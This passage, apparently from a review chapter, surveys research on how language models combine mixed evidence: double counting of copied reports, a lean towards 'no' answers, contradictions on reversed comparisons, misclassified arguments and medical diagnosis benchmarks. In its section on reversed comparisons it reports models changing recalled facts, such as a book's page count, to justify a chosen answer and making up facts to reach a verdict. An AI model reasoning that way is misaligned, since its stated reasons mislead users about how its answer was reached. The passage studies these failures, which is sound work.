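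To study repetition, Naphade asked each model 200 questions without documents, then gave it an increasing number of documents, up to ten, that all opposed its answer. In one condition, these were distinct documents from the web, and in the other, they were paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the models changed their answers and, when they did, how many documents it took on average.

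| Model | Changed, distinct documents | Changed, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed the answer more often than distinct documents did, by 6 to 12 percentage points, but it took more of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents had more effect when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade suggests that the models mistake repetition for agreement among sources. Part of the gap may also come from a shortage of distinct documents. A model can write ten paraphrases of any document, but GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, so some questions may have run out.

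All the documents in that experiment were on one side, so it measures how easily repetition persuades a model, not whether the model ignores opposing evidence. Naphade also ran a version in which the prompt began with one document on each side. The models still changed their answers, but less often and only after more documents. For Llama 3.1 70B, extra paraphrases lost their effect faster than extra distinct documents, but for some of the smaller models, paraphrases still had the stronger effect in certain set-ups.

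Document order had a smaller effect. With one document on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its earlier answer when the document that agreed with that answer came first.

Asking the model which document mattered does not reliably detect any of this. Naphade removed each document in turn to find the one whose removal changed the probabilities most, then asked Llama 3.1 70B to name it. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

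### Three paraphrases against two independent reports

Suppose a model investigating the warehouse fire finds five reports. Three are news articles that blame the wiring, but all three paraphrase one electrician's statement. A fire inspector and a laboratory, working separately, each conclude that the fire was not electrical. For simplicity, assume that each report is right 65% of the time, whatever the truth is. A report that the fire was electrical then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 13/7, and a report that it was not has a ratio of 7/13.

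Starting from even odds and counting every report separately gives

13/7 × 13/7 × 13/7 × 7/13 × 7/13 = 13/7,

which is a probability of 65% that the fire was electrical. Counting the electrician once gives

13/7 × 7/13 × 7/13 = 7/13,

or 35%. The naive count reverses the answer even though it includes every report on both sides. From the outside, the result could look the same as one-sided use of evidence.

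Counting each source once is correct only if the repeats add nothing. If three journalists each interviewed the electrician, their agreement makes it less likely that one of them misheard, so their reports together should count for more than one report but less than three independent ones. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much weight to give repeated reports that are each right 65% of the time. The weight depends on how strongly the accuracy of one report is correlated with that of another from the same source. The last column of the table applies their weights to the fire.

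| Correlation between reports from one source | Independent reports that three are worth | Probability of an electrical fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (they err independently) | 3 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 39% |
| 1 (exact repeats) | 1 | 35% |

The three articles outweigh the inspector and the laboratory only if they are worth more than two independent reports.

The right grouping can also change with the question. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records a model sees from the number of independent origins behind them, and notes that two articles may share one measurement for one claim but carry independent evidence for another. The same news articles might all repeat what the electrician said about the cause of the fire but quote different witnesses on when it started. Deleting two of them as duplicates would then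 lose evidence about the start time.

### Whether models count sources or copies

Some recent models can do this calculation almost perfectly when the prompt gives them the numbers. Shao and colleagues created 2,976 artificial cases, each with six reports from two sources, and told the models how reliable and how correlated the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both using extended reasoning at low effort, gave three agreeing reports from one source almost exactly the weights in the table. Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning off, gave them too much weight at every level and treated three exact repeats as about 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna, also with reasoning off, generally gave the reports too little weight, staying close to the starting probability. The models also differ in other ways, so we cannot conclude from this comparison that reasoning made the difference.

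Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction almost exactly. When the reports from each source were independent, this typically moved their answers about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were exact repeats.

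Real documents seldom come with a stated correlation, and copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 19% of 200,000 news articles nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. They then gave models false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to check them against. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. Neither model is reasoning-tuned.

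Gemini 2.5 Pro, run with the least extended reasoning it allows, responded more to varied wording than to the number of reports. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report, 76% after three identical copies (a difference that could be chance), and all of them after three differently worded reports. When a note in the prompt identified the identical copies as reprints of one story, it accepted none. With a similar note on the reworded reports, it still accepted 36%. All the reports in these tests agreed with one another, so the tests measure double counting, not neglect of an opposing side.

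A model can also correctly identify that two documents share a source and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning at medium effort on the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first received the main report of a clinical trial called STRIVE. When asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, it correctly rejected a later analysis of STRIVE in all 10 attempts. When asked in separate conversations to weigh the evidence, it labelled the same analysis as independent corroboration in all 5 attempts.

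The same thing happened with two other treatments, although GPT-5.5 never made the mistake when the added document was an exact repeat. In two later sets of runs, an instruction to combine evidence by trial reduced the error from 4 of 5 attempts to none, and the model still gave weight to the independent trial. Five medical claims are too few to estimate how often the error occurs, but they show that what a model recognizes can fail to affect the answer it commits to when extended reasoning is on. Xu found the same in fact-checking with extended reasoning off or at its minimum.

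### Mixed results from experiments

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on mixed evidence with extended reasoning turned on. Each case states a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. The model receives results from up to 16 related experiments, some supporting the hypothesis, some opposing it and some inconclusive, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. Igoe and colleagues compared the probabilities before and after each new result.

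Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high reasoning effort, raised their probabilities on average after supporting results and lowered them after opposing ones. So neither model generally ignored one side, though either may have done so in individual cases that the averages don't show. Their main error was changing their probabilities more than the results justified. Given one true and one false hypothesis, each model rated the true one higher about three quarters of the time, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

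Igoe and colleagues also changed the order of the evidence they gave to an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning reduced the advantage of the first result by a factor of about 1.12 in the odds, enough to lower a probability from 53% to 50%.

Combining two results caused a much larger error. When the model answered without reasoning, the joint effect of one supporting and one matched opposing result differed from the sum of their separate effects by a factor of 5.7 in the odds. Testing a model on one document at a time can therefore miss errors that appear only when the prompt contains both sides. After Igoe and colleagues trained the model with a reward for accurate probabilities, the factor fell below 1.3, whether or not the model reasoned before answering.

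## Yes-or-no questions and the pull of negative wording

Many tests of how models use evidence end in a yes-or-no question. Asking the question both ways helps distinguish a model that ignores supporting evidence from one that tends to answer "no" however the question is worded. In the warehouse example, one could ask whether the wiring started the fire and then, in a new conversation, whether something else did.

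| What the model does | "Did the wiring start the fire?" | "Did something else start the fire?" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the supporting evidence | Yes | No |
| Uses only the opposing evidence | No | Yes |
| Always answers "no" | No | No |
| Always answers "yes" | Yes | Yes |

A model that ignores one side of the evidence can still give compatible answers. A model that favours one word contradicts itself.

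### Measuring the lean towards "no"

In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) turned ordinary questions into yes-or-no questions by adding a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" To create questions whose correct answer was "no", they had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer. They tested GPT-4 and four small open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and questions that require several facts. None of the models is reasoning-tuned.

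When the models answered "yes", they were usually right, but they answered "no" to many questions whose correct answer was "yes". This could be sensible caution. Most possible answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, so a model that cannot solve the problem has some reason to doubt the answer it is given.

Yu and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. A language model contains many attention heads, components that control how much the processing of each word draws on earlier words. Each head does this by giving every earlier word a weight. The prompt told the model to answer "Yes" or "No", so both words had weights to compare. For each word after the instruction, the negative attention score calculates

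(weight on "Yes" + weight on "No") × log(weight on "No" ÷ weight on "Yes")

and adds up the results. Suppose that at one word, a head gives "No" a weight of 0.3 and "Yes" a weight of 0.1. That word contributes 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44. Weights of 0.03 and 0.01 have the same ratio but contribute only 0.04, because the head hardly draws on either word. Equal weights contribute 0, and a head that favours "Yes" gets a negative score.

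In the four open models, the total score over all heads correlated with the model's confidence in "no", with coefficients between 0.36 and 0.63. The highest-scoring heads for different kinds of question overlapped by 74% to 80%. These heads therefore seem to favour "no" whatever the question is about, which suggests a bias in the answer rather than a failure to weigh particular evidence.

A correlation cannot show that the heads cause the bias. Stronger evidence is that further training of the highest-scoring heads reduced wrong "no" answers relative to wrong "yes" answers. However, the correct answer to every training example was "yes", so the training may simply have taught the models to say "yes" more often. Yu and colleagues stopped the training early to limit this effect.

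### "No" in place of "I don't know"

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025), separated the word "no" from its meaning by posing each question in two formats. One was a yes-or-no question, such as whether restaurants associate meatballs with the wrong country of origin. The other asked the model to choose between two statements, one saying that they do and one saying that they don't. Choosing the second statement means the same as answering "no", but the model doesn't have to write the word.

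For each format, they subtracted the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" from its accuracy on those where it was "no". Their negative bias score is half the difference between the two formats' gaps. Suppose a model gets 90% of the "no" questions and 60% of the "yes" questions right in the yes-or-no format, a gap of 0.30. If the gap is 0.04 when it chooses between statements, its score is half of 0.26, or 0.13. A model that tended to judge the claims themselves false would show a similar gap in both formats and score close to 0.

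Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models, none of them reasoning-tuned, on seven datasets. They sorted the questions by whether each model knew the correct answer, believed a wrong one or lacked the relevant knowledge. The bias toward answering "no" was strongest when the model lacked the knowledge, with a positive bias score in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the models use "no" as a shortcut when they don't know the answer.

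Results from giving models the option not to answer support this. Among questions that GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer and whose correct answer was "yes", it used the option in place of 62% of its "no" answers but only 34% of its "yes" answers. The option also led Qwen2.5 7B to withdraw 60% of its correct answers to questions that it had the knowledge to answer and whose correct answer was "no".

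Putting the relevant facts in the prompt reduced the bias, although some remained when the model had started with wrong or missing knowledge. Asking the model to reason step by step usually increased the bias. It improved accuracy when the model chose between statements, but in the yes-or-no format it helped only slightly or reduced accuracy. The chains of thought were short and came from ordinary models, so the result may not apply to extended reasoning.

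The attention score does not fully explain this pattern. Supplied facts lowered the score sharply, and the bias shrank too. But the score also fell slightly with self-written reasoning, when the bias usually grew.

Changing the format often reduced the problem. When the prompt listed "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options, three of the four models leaned less towards "no" and usually became more accurate.

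These results don't show that the models ignored supporting evidence. The bias was strongest when the prompt contained no facts and the model had learned none, so there was little evidence to ignore. When the prompt contained the facts, ignoring them may have caused some wrong "no" answers. But if a model ignores the same facts in both formats, the error cancels out of the negative bias score.

### Reversing the order of a comparison

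Asking a model a question and its reverse can expose a contradiction without any measure of confidence or attention. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", comparing such things as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the positions of places. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". The prompt included an instruction to think step by step but no facts, so the models had to rely on what they remembered.

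One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River, at about 23° north in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat at about 24° south in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question 200 times. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered "no" 198 times, typically on the grounds that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered "yes" for the same reason, but it answered "no" 126 times, often on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It is unclear from the paper's list of models whether extended reasoning was on.

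In other pairs, the model changed a fact instead of its method. Asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro said in 7 of 10 replies that *The Great Hunt* had over 800 pages. When asked the reverse question, it put the length at about 600 pages in all 10 replies. It kept *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages, which let it answer "yes" to both questions.

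Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as contradictory only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general tendency on that type of question. The table gives the rates for most of the models.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |
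| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On, up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Not reasoning-tuned | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not reasoning-tuned | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 1.84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not reasoning-tuned | 2.09% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not reasoning-tuned | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not reasoning-tuned | 7.42% |
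| GPT-4o-mini | Not reasoning-tuned | 13.49% |

The models with extended reasoning contradicted themselves least, but GPT-4o, which did not use it, did as well as DeepSeek-R1. More reasoning did not always help. With the lower reasoning limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one response without a definite answer on 27% of the questions, often because it lacked the information. With the higher limit, this fell to 6.5%, but in some cases the model made up facts to reach a "yes" or "no".

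Ambiguous questions could explain some of the lowest rates, but they are unlikely to explain a rate of 13%. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguity and judged about 2% of them ambiguous. In one contradictory pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the areas of the city of Mérida and another city, and published figures for Mérida's area range from 27 to 59 square kilometres.

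The test also does not show a general pull towards "no", because the same model could lean towards "yes" on one type of comparison and "no" on another. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could partly predict this lean from the model's internal state before it began to reason, which suggests that an initial answer influenced the reasoning.

Choosing facts to fit an answer resembles one-sided use of evidence, but a differently worded question might also lead a model to recall different facts and reason honestly from them. Among models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had the same facts but a different argument. Differences in recall cannot explain those cases, but they still show inconsistency between two conversations rather than neglect of evidence that the model had in front of it.

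### Leaning towards "yes"

Models can also agree too readily. In an example from *FramingQA* (2026), a model had to sort a legal query whose correct subject was "courts". The model answered "yes" both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" It also agreed both that the query was a "consumer" question and that it was not one.

When the question included a reason, the model no longer contradicted itself, but both of its answers were wrong. It agreed that this was a courts question "based on" the user's unhappiness with a shop that had closed, and it rejected the negated version, even though that reason does not support the classification. The model may have judged only whether the query belonged under "courts" and ignored the reason. This is one example from an unnamed model, so it cannot show how common such contradictions or wrong answers are.

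*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that "Is it not probable that...?" can sound like a request for a "yes". A model that says "yes" to both this question and "Is it probable that...?" may therefore have read the negative question as a polite way of making the same claim. Asking "Is it improbable that...?" avoids this problem.

A model's readiness to believe statements can also hide a tendency to answer "no". Metales and colleagues found that small models accepted most of a set of false claims after reading three copies of the same report. If such a model also tends to answer "no", the two biases could partly cancel out and make the model look balanced.

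Negative wording can affect a model's judgements even when the model isn't answering a user's yes-or-no questions. For example, developers often have one model grade another's work against a list of criteria. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), Bagaria and colleagues predicted a model judge's verdicts well above chance from the wording of the criteria alone. Criteria that contained negation words tended to receive negative verdicts. When they reversed the meaning of a criterion, the judge often kept its verdict. Differences in strictness would not explain this, though people might use negation words for stricter requirements.

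### Supporting arguments classed as opposing

A model can use a piece of evidence but count it for the wrong side. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if arguments from debate websites supported or opposed a claim. One claim was that adding iron to the ocean risks increasing the production of nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. The argument was that algae that grow after iron is added may release nitrous oxide. This plainly supports the claim, but DeepSeek-R1, which always uses extended reasoning, classified it as opposing.

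Pietroń and colleagues suggest that the word "may" and the mention of a harmful effect misled the model. It is also possible that DeepSeek-R1 responded to the argument's opposition to adding iron to the ocean, even though the argument supports the claim that doing so is risky. GPT-4o seems to have made a similar mistake on a claim that countries with laxer gun laws have more suicides. It classed an argument against the claim as supporting it, probably because the argument favoured access to guns.

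The iron example is one error by a model that classified 90% of the debate-website arguments correctly, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. The error matters because counting evidence for the wrong side distorts a conclusion more than leaving it out. In the warehouse example, all the evidence together gives a 40% probability of an electrical fault. Leaving out the burned fuse box, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, lowers the probability to 14%. Counting it against an electrical fault, with a ratio of 1/4, lowers the probability to 4%.

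A follow-up study by Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) suggests that topic affects the direction of these errors. It analysed mistakes by three models with a built-in reasoning mode: GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained further with DeepSeek-R1. The most common error on the death penalty was to class a neutral statement as opposing it (43% of errors), while on legalising marijuana it was to class a neutral statement as supporting it (33%). A general pull towards negative answers would not produce both patterns.

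Multiple negations accounted for only about 154 errors. Sentences with contrasts such as "but" or "although" accounted for about 6,900, and in some of these the models relied on the first half of the sentence and overlooked the conclusion. For example, gpt-oss-120b missed the point of a sentence that began by supporting gun rights and then called for action to keep guns out of the wrong hands. This resembles one-sided use of evidence within a single sentence. However, in over 60% of the errors with contrasts, the model had found an argument in a statement labelled neutral, so most of these errors do not involve a missed conclusion.

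Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers. A researcher reviewed 442 cases on abortion in which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels, and the researcher agreed with the model in 87.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

A model's earlier answers can affect its next one even when they concern something else. In *AMEL*, Sid-Ali (2026) had 11 models judge whether computer code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each model judged the same items in a new conversation and after 5 to 50 other judgements, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The main experiment involved 75,898 calls to the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with extended reasoning off and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the minimum it allows. The models accessed through their developers' services could write at most 100 tokens, too few for a long chain of thought.

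The table gives the average change in the share of answers and the effect size d, which is that average divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Earlier answers | Average change | d |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.107 | −0.32 |
| 90% "yes" | +0.049 | +0.19 |
| Evenly split | −0.097 | −0.32 |
| All histories | −0.052 | −0.17 |

Taken literally, the paper's formula implies that every type of history in the table made "yes" more common. The formula measures the change in the share of "no" answers after a mostly "no" or evenly split history, and the change in the share of "yes" answers after a mostly "yes" history. A negative figure in the first two cases therefore means fewer "no" answers. A smaller test of GPT-4.1 Nano is consistent with this reading, because the probability of "yes" rose after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories. Sid-Ali instead interprets the figures as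 a pull towards the more common earlier answer, with evenly split histories also pushing models towards "no".

The direction of the effect is therefore unclear, but its size does not depend on the direction. On the same items, a mostly "no" history changed the share of answers by an average of 16.6 percentage points and a mostly "yes" history by 10.2, a ratio of 1.62. Five earlier judgements had about as much effect as fifty. The overall effect was larger on items where the model's answers had varied most without a history (d = −0.34) than on items where they had never varied (d = −0.15).

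Sid-Ali tested whether the word "no" or the act of rejecting something caused the difference between histories by changing the question from "Is this code production-ready?" to "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" meant approval. Histories full of "no" still had slightly more effect on GPT-4.1 Nano, but the difference almost disappeared for Llama 3.2 3B. With only 21 items per model, chance could explain both results.

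Verdicts on other pieces of code are not evidence about the next one. A model that gives them weight is using irrelevant information, though it may still have considered everything in the new code. Sid-Ali recommends starting a new conversation for each item, which removes the influence whatever its direction.

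## Medical findings that point in different directions

Doctors usually work from mixed evidence, because several diseases can explain the same complaint and few patients have every sign of their disease. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a short case to show what using all the findings involves. A 55-year-old man who smokes and has high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department after two hours of crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm. He is sweating, and a recording of his heart's electrical activity (an ECG) shows a change typical of a heart attack. Breathing does not affect the pain, and he has no fever or swelling in one leg.

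The pain, the sweating and the ECG support a heart attack. The last three findings are signs the patient doesn't have, and they matter mainly because of another possible diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism). An embolism can also cause sudden chest pain, but that pain often gets worse with each breath, and the clot often comes from a leg vein, which can make the leg swell. Without those signs, an embolism is less likely, so a heart attack is more likely.

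Some invented figures show how much the absence of a sign can matter. Suppose that breathing worsens the pain in 60% of patients with an embolism and 20% of other patients with chest pain, and that one leg is swollen in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 3 for an embolism when it is present. When it is absent, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, for painful breathing and 0.7/0.9, or 7/9, for the swollen leg. The absence of swelling is weaker evidence against an embolism because most patients with an embolism have no swelling either. If the probability of an embolism is 20% before anyone checks for these signs, and the signs are independent, the results are as follows.

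| What the record contains | Odds of an embolism | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs present | 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4 | 69% |
| Nothing, because nobody checked | 1/4 | 20% |
| Both signs recorded as absent | 1/4 × 1/2 × 7/9 = 7/72 | 9% |

A model can therefore make two opposite mistakes. If it ignores findings recorded as absent, its estimate stays at 20% when it should fall to 9%. If it treats an unasked question as a "no", it counts opposing evidence that nobody collected, and its estimate wrongly falls to 9%.

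### Absent, or never asked

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) is about the second mistake. In its example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot doesn't ask how the pain began and recommends routine follow-up.

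Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient's history was cut to 20% of its full content, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not get longer. Sivanathan and colleagues do not name the models or give their reasoning settings.

A benchmark can separate the two situations by tracking what the model has asked. In *MedConsultBench*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) store each fact about a simulated patient as a separate item, including absences such as "no chest pain". The patient reveals an item only when the model asks a suitable question. They tested 19 models and found that many correct diagnoses followed incomplete questioning.

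### Similar patients with different diagnoses

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SUP-MIMIC*, tested whether models can tell apart patients whose records look alike. Using intensive care records from a public database, they gave the model 448 items from a patient's first 24 hours, such as blood tests, vital signs and existing conditions, and asked whether the patient had a particular disease. The benchmark covers 200 diseases and takes the correct answers from the diagnosis codes for that stay.

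To build pairs of patients for a disease, Yu and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to find the 20 items that best predicted the disease. They then measured the distance between two patients as their average difference on those items. The difference on a numerical item is a fraction of its full range, and the difference on a yes-or-no item is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't. If two patients differ by 0.1 on temperature and 0.3 on a blood test, and only one has diabetes, their distance on these three items is (0.1 + 0.3 + 1)/3, or 0.47.

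In a divergence pair, one patient has the disease and the other doesn't, yet the two are more alike than three quarters of the pairs who share the disease. In one example, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed pneumonia in one patient but gave a similar diagnosis for a second patient, whose antibody results pointed to a flare of lupus, an immune disease. In a convergence pair, both patients have the disease but are less alike than three quarters of such pairs.

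The contradiction is between two patients, and neither patient's record has to contain mixed evidence, so SUP-MIMIC measures errors related to one-sidedness more than one-sidedness itself. It may also include pairs that nobody could tell apart, because it pairs patients who match on the most informative items. Three doctors agreed that the 448 items were enough for a reliable diagnosis, but Yu and colleagues do not report how well the doctors did on the pairs.

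A model passes a pair only if it gets both patients right, so guessing would pass 25% of pairs. The table shows results for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Reasoning-tuned? | Single patients correct | Divergence pairs correct | Convergence pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Yes | 52% | 33% | 40% |
| MedReason-8B | Yes | 44% | 22% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Optional mode, setting not reported | 40% | 30% | 32% |
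| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Optional mode, setting not reported | 27% | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | No | 48% | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 56% | 27% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 36% | 20% | 22% |

Reasoning-tuned models had no consistent advantage. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B did best on convergence pairs, but MedReason-8B, also trained on medical reasoning, did worse than GPT-4o on both kinds of pair. Both models also had medical training, so it is unclear from HuatuoGPT's results whether the reasoning training or the medical training helped. The prompt also required a single block of structured output with nothing before it, which may have stopped some models from writing their usual chain of thought.

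The pair scores need some caution because Mistral-7B reportedly got both patients right in 28% of convergence pairs but only 16% of individual patients right. Both figures can be correct only if they count patients differently.

Many of the errors occurred because the models leaned towards answering "no". GPT-4o recognised the disease in 50% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those who didn't, and the other models showed similar gaps. In a separate analysis, Yu and colleagues slightly lowered the confidence required for a "yes", and the share of sick patients that GPT-4o identified rose from 52% to 65%. In those extra cases, the evidence had raised the model's confidence, but not quite enough to change its answer.

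### What 128,904 wrong answers can show

Yu and colleagues sorted all the wrong answers into four types.

| Type of failure | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial neglect | 34.0% | Noted individual cues but did not combine them |
| Feature misweighting | 23.1% | Gave a finding too much or too little weight |
| Comorbidity conflation | 22.7% | Confused the disease with the patient's other conditions |
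| Biomarker omission | 20.3% | Named a key marker in its rationale but left it out of the decision |

Combinatorial neglect made up nearly half the errors of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which is reasoning-tuned. This error matters because several findings can establish a diagnosis together even when none would alone. A model that dismisses each one as inconclusive can mention every finding and still reach the wrong answer. Biomarker omission looks more like the gap between recognition and commitment that Xu found in fact-checking.

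The percentages are hard to rely on, however, because Yu and colleagues describe their method only as "structured rationale analysis". They do not say whether people or a model assigned the types, what rules they used, or how often two labellers agreed. They report near-perfect agreement among the three doctors, but only on which measurements were relevant to a disease.

Some published examples also don't fit their labels. Given a patient in shock with very low sodium, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that this could resemble an adrenal crisis, a dangerous shortage of adrenal hormones. It then answered "no" to an adrenal disorder, mainly because the patient's potassium was low at first, and such a crisis typically raises it. This example is labeled biomarker omission, but the model explained why it overruled the supporting signs, so it may have misjudged their weight rather than omitted them. In another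 example, labeled combinatorial neglect, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B answered "yes" to a clotting disorder in a convergence pair. Both patients in such a pair have the disease, so "yes" should be correct.

Even perfect labels would describe the rationale, which may not reflect what caused the answer. The prompt listed the "yes" or "no" before the explanation, so a model that followed this order had already answered when it wrote its reasons. The prompt also banned "uncertain" and told the model to keep its answer and explanation consistent, which would encourage it to explain away anything that didn't fit. A marker in the rationale therefore shows that the model could identify it, but not that the model considered it before answering. Testing that would require changing the record, as with the warehouse file.

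The rationales are still useful for spotting errors in the argument itself. MedReason-8B rejected a diagnosis of alcoholic psychosis that the patient did have, partly because the record contained no history of heavy drinking and no hallucinations or tremor. The models received structured data without doctors' notes, so those items may have been missing because the data had no place for them.

### Studies that disagree

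Doctors also face mixed evidence when they compare treatments. A systematic review collects the studies on a question, judges their quality and usually pools their results. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MedEvidence, from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit known for such reviews. They gave 24 models the same studies the reviewers used, as full texts or abstracts, and asked 284 questions, such as whether a treatment makes strokes more common, less common or neither. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

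The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60%. Neither is reasoning-tuned. The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", and somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data". They did worst on "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly and tended to choose a more definite answer, often "no difference". The two are easy to confuse, but "no difference" is a finding about the treatment, while "uncertain effect" means that the studies are not enough to determine what the effect is.

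One of these questions was whether daily testing of pupils exposed to COVID-19 led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a figure that covered only infections with symptoms. None of the 24 models got this question right.

Models were less accurate when the studies were weak or did not individually match the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every study on its own led to the reviewers' answer, but on only 41% where none did. Part of this gap comes from the measurement, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to judge what each study showed. If it misread a study, it would probably record that the study disagreed with the review, then get the full question wrong for the same reason.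 Disagreement among studies also cannot explain all the errors, since no model reached 60% on questions with only one study.

Studies can seem to disagree when they don't, which is part of the difficulty. In three trials, researchers cleaned newborns' umbilical cords with an antiseptic and compared death rates with those of babies who received ordinary dry care. A risk ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the antiseptic.

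| Trial | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.98 |
| Nepal | 0.76 | 0.55 to 1.04 |
| Pakistan | 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.85 |

The interval for Nepal includes 1, so that trial alone found no statistically significant difference. But its estimate is close to the one from Bangladesh and supports the same conclusion. A simple pooled estimate, which gives more precise trials more weight, is 0.75, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.87. A model that cited the Nepal trial as evidence of no effect would treat weak supporting evidence as opposing evidence.

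Conflicting findings may explain some of the models' errors. Several studies found that antibiotics before breast cancer surgery significantly reduced infections, and several found no significant reduction. The reviewers concluded that antibiotics lower the risk, but only two of the 24 models agreed. DeepSeek V3 was one of the two, though it did not try to pool the results.

DeepSeek V3 also made the opposite mistake of overstating the conflict between findings. Three trials of a device that closes a small hole in the heart found no significant reduction in strokes in their main analyses, though one found a benefit in secondary analyses. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", while 16 models correctly answered "no difference".

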